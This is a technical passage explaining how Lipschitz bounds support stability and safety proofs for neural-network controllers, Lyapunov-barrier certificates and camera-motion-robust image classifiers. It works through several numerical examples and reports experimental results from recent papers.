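When $GL < 1$, rearranging gives

$$\|\Delta y\| \le \frac{G}{1 - GL}\,\|\Delta w\| .$$

The requirement $GL < 1$ is the small-gain condition. With $G = 2$ and $L = 0.4$, the loop magnifies disturbances at most tenfold.

The small-gain condition ignores signs, so it rejects many good controllers. The system $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t + w_t$ has gain 10, because a constant input of 1 eventually moves $x$ by 10. The condition therefore requires $L < 0.1$. The controller $u = -0.5x$ violates it, but the resulting loop, $x_{t+1} = 0.4\,x_t + w_t$, settles faster than the system does on its own. The controller $u = +0.5x$ makes the loop unstable but has the same Lipschitz constant, so no test that uses only $G$ and $L$ can distinguish the two controllers.

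If the physical system is unstable on its own, like an upright pendulum, it has no finite gain and the condition can never hold. A controller can still stabilize such a system, as $u = -0.5x$ does for $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$. But a controller with a Lipschitz constant $L$ below 0.1 is too weak to do so, because the distance between two states grows at every step by a factor of at least $1.1 - L$, which is greater than 1.

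### Networks with stability built in

*Neural Networks in the Loop* (Manchester, Wang and Barbara, 2026) reviews network designs that use integral quadratic constraints to keep more information than a single gain. These constraints, a tool from control theory, describe a component by inequalities between its inputs and outputs, such as the slope inequality used in LipSDP. As in the Sandwich layer, the weights satisfy the constraints by construction. The designs include recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, and their guarantees include stability as well as a Lipschitz bound.

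One application is an observer, a model that estimates a system's hidden state from its measurements. Suppose a learned observer updates a robot's estimated position, and for any fixed measurement the update has constant 0.9 in the previous estimate. Suppose also that, given the true position, the update would predict the next one to within 2 cm. If the first estimate is 5 m off, the error after 50 steps is at most

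$$0.9^{50} \times 5\ \text{m} + 9.95 \times 0.02\ \text{m} \approx 0.22\ \text{m} .$$

The design of the network can guarantee the 0.9. The 2 cm depends on how well the model fits the robot, so measuring it on test drives doesn't prove that it will hold on new ones.

*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) presents a recurrent model whose inverse is also contracting and Lipschitz, so the inverse can reliably reconstruct the input sequence from the outputs.

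### From grid points to a whole region

A safety proof for a controller has to cover all of the infinitely many states in a region. As with the error bound for Gaussian processes, a grid and a Lipschitz constant reduce this to a finite number of checks. Suppose the safety condition is $g(x) > 0$, $L$ is a Lipschitz bound for $g$, and every state in the region is within $h$ of a grid point. If $g$ exceeds $Lh$ at every grid point, it is positive throughout the region, because it can fall by at most $Lh$ between a state and its nearest grid point.

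This check can show that a network is a safe substitute for a slower controller. Model predictive control chooses each action by optimizing over a forecast, which can take too long for a fast machine, so engineers train networks to imitate it. If the network and the original controller have constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, their difference has constant $L_1 + L_2$, so checking the imitation error on a grid can bound it over the whole region. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that the network keeps the original's safety and stability guarantees if this error stays within the limit the original tolerates.

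The Lipschitz constant can also help check a Lyapunov function $V$, which assigns a number to each state. This number must decrease along every path until the system reaches its resting point or goal, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. With such a function, we can prove that the system settles without computing its paths. If the controlled system moves from $x$ to $F(x)$ in one step, the quantity to check is the decrease $g(x) = V(x) - V(F(x))$, which has the Lipschitz bound $L_V(1 + L_F)$.

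For example, let $F(x) = 0.9x$ and $V(x) = |x|$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1. The decrease is $0.1|x|$, and the bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1.9. If we check the midpoints of intervals of width 0.01, then $h = 0.005$, and the decrease at each midpoint has to exceed $1.9h = 0.0095$. This proves the condition only for states more than 0.1 from the resting point. The smallest Lipschitz constant of the decrease is 0.1, and using it would prove the condition on the same grid for all states more than 0.01 away. No grid can complete the proof at the resting point, where the decrease is zero, so proofs of this kind leave out a small region around it.

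### What a grid costs, and how splitting helps

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At a spacing of 0.01, the interval from $-1$ to 1 needs 200 midpoints. Two variables need $200^2 = 40{,}000$, and six need $200^6 = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$. At a million checks per second, the two-variable grid takes 0.04 seconds and the six-variable grid takes about two years.

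If the Lipschitz bound is ten times too large, the points must be ten times closer together, which multiplies their number by 100 in two dimensions and by a million in six.

Adaptive splitting adds points only where they are needed. The algorithm starts with a few large boxes and checks the centre of each. If the value there exceeds $L$ times the distance to the farthest point of the box, the whole box is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm splits it. In the one-dimensional example, proving the condition from 0.01 to 1 with the bound of 1.9 takes about 890 equal intervals, but it can be done with 44 intervals that lengthen with distance from the resting point. Each box can also have its own local constant, which often falls as the box shrinks. In the worst case, though, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with dimension.

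Training can make a network easier to check in this way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, split the state space into boxes during training and reuse them for the final proof. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, verification was more than 11 times faster than with the previous best method, and the region from which the controller provably brings the drone to rest was 164 times larger.

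### Learned certificates that survive disturbances

A barrier function proves that a system never enters an unsafe region. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, train one network $V$ to do this and also prove that the system reaches its goal. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- $V \le \beta$ at every starting state;
- $V \ge \alpha$ at every unsafe state, with $\alpha > \beta$;
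- $V$ falls by at least $\epsilon$ at every step outside the goal, wherever $V \le \beta$.

If $V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and only decreases along a path, it can never reach $\alpha$, so the path stays safe. The path must also reach the goal eventually, because $V$ has a lower limit and falls by at least $\epsilon$ at each step outside the goal. With $\beta = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.005$ and $V \geq 0$ outside the goal, this takes at most 200 steps.

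Now suppose that a gust of wind or a modelling error shifts each next state by up to $\delta$. This can raise $V$ by at most $L\delta$, so $V$ still falls if

$$\delta < \frac{\epsilon}{L} .$$

The formula resembles a certified radius, with the guaranteed decrease $\epsilon$ in place of the margin. It can never certify a disturbance larger than the system's shortest step. If a step moves the state by a distance $s$, then $V$ can fall by at most $Ls$ in that step, so $\epsilon / L$ cannot exceed $s$.

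Wang and colleagues ran experiments on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two dimensions. Their certificate networks had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 ReLU neurons. They trained each network with its controller, then searched with the verifier Marabou for states that broke a condition. They added nearby states to the training data and repeated the process until Marabou found none. One robust method penalized the product bound when it exceeded a target of 3 for the pendulum and 1 for docking. Another required an extra decrease of $L\delta$ at every training state, and a third trained on disturbed states found by an attack.

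The table gives the largest $\ell_\infty$ disturbance per step that Marabou could certify, in the main test and averaged over five reruns.

| Training | Pendulum, main test | Pendulum, reruns | Docking, main test | Docking, reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Penalty on product bound | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |
| Extra decrease of $L\delta$ | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
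| Attacked states | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |

In the main test, the pendulum's certified disturbance was 5.6 times as large with the penalty as with ordinary training. Over the reruns, the factor was only 1.7, and training on attacked states did slightly better than the penalty. The reruns reproduced the docking result, with a factor of about 1.9.

These figures come from Marabou's search, and the Lipschitz formula alone would certify much less. For the pendulum, converting the bound of 3 to the $\ell_\infty$ norm multiplies it by $\sqrt2$, so the formula gives $0.005 / 4.24 \approx 0.0012$, a seventh of what Marabou proved. For docking, the formula gives 0.005 instead of 0.0172. The final certificate sets $V$ to $-10$ in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so $V$ jumps at their edges and has no Lipschitz constant there. The formula does not cover a disturbance that pushes the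 state across an edge, so Marabou has to check that case directly.

The penalty seems most useful for training smoother certificates. When an attack shifted every state by up to 0.03, the docking controllers trained with the penalty succeeded from all 10,000 random starts, compared with 41% for ordinary training and 51% for training on attacked states. A target of 0.8 instead of 1 was too strict for training to converge within 12 hours.

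Both tasks are small, one with two state variables and the other with four. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, report that such certificates are hard to learn and even harder to verify for complex systems. They divide the work among a sequence of simpler certificates.

### Certifying a classifier against camera motion

A small camera rotation, like a one-pixel shift of an image, changes too many pixel values for an ordinary $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ certificate to cover. But the rotation can be described by a single number, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel et al., 2026) uses this to reduce a problem with thousands of dimensions to many one-dimensional problems.

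Their method assumes that the camera looks at a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. A formula called a homography then maps each pixel of the new image to the position in the original image that supplies its value. As the angle changes, each pixel's value follows a curve. The method samples this curve and fits straight lines just above and below it, but the lines may still cross the curve between samples.

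A Lipschitz search repairs the lines. Let $J$ be the amount by which the curve crosses a line, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz bound for $J$. On an interval from $a$ to $b$,

$$J \le \frac{J(a) + J(b)}{2} + \frac{L\,(b - a)}{2} .$$

The search splits every interval whose bound exceeds the largest violation found so far by more than a set tolerance. When no such interval is left, it shifts the line by the largest violation plus the tolerance, which puts the whole curve on the correct side. A separate verifier, Venus, then checks whether the network's answer can change for any image within the lines. The Lipschitz constants describe the camera's geometry and the image, so the method does not need to know the network's constant.

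These constants can be large. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning the camera by one degree shifts the centre of the image by about 17 pixels, and a pixel's value may rise and fall several times during the turn. Durand and colleagues reduced the computing time by splitting the intervals earlier and processing pixels in parallel. For image rotations of up to 5 degrees on CIFAR-10, their version took 99 seconds per image, compared with 910 for the 2024 algorithm it builds on.

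The tests used networks from a verification competition and 100 images per data set. The table gives the percentage of images for which it was proved that the network's answer was correct and would not change.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways), up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (turning up or down), up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning left or right), up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
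| Forwards, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertically, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

On MNIST, the share for yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 0% at 10. Durand and colleagues read the results as evidence of systematic weaknesses, but a failed proof does not mean that a real camera movement would change the answer, because the lines also allow images that no camera could produce. On the traffic signs, 178 of the checks also timed out.

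The aviation test used a network that judges whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Its training had no robustness objective. Durand and colleagues could certify 1% of the test images against rotations of 1 degree and 16% against camera shifts of 10 cm, a distance an aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second travels in less than two milliseconds.

These tests vary one movement at a time. A camera on an aircraft can shift along and rotate about three axes at once, and a proof for that case would have to split a six-dimensional region into smaller parts.
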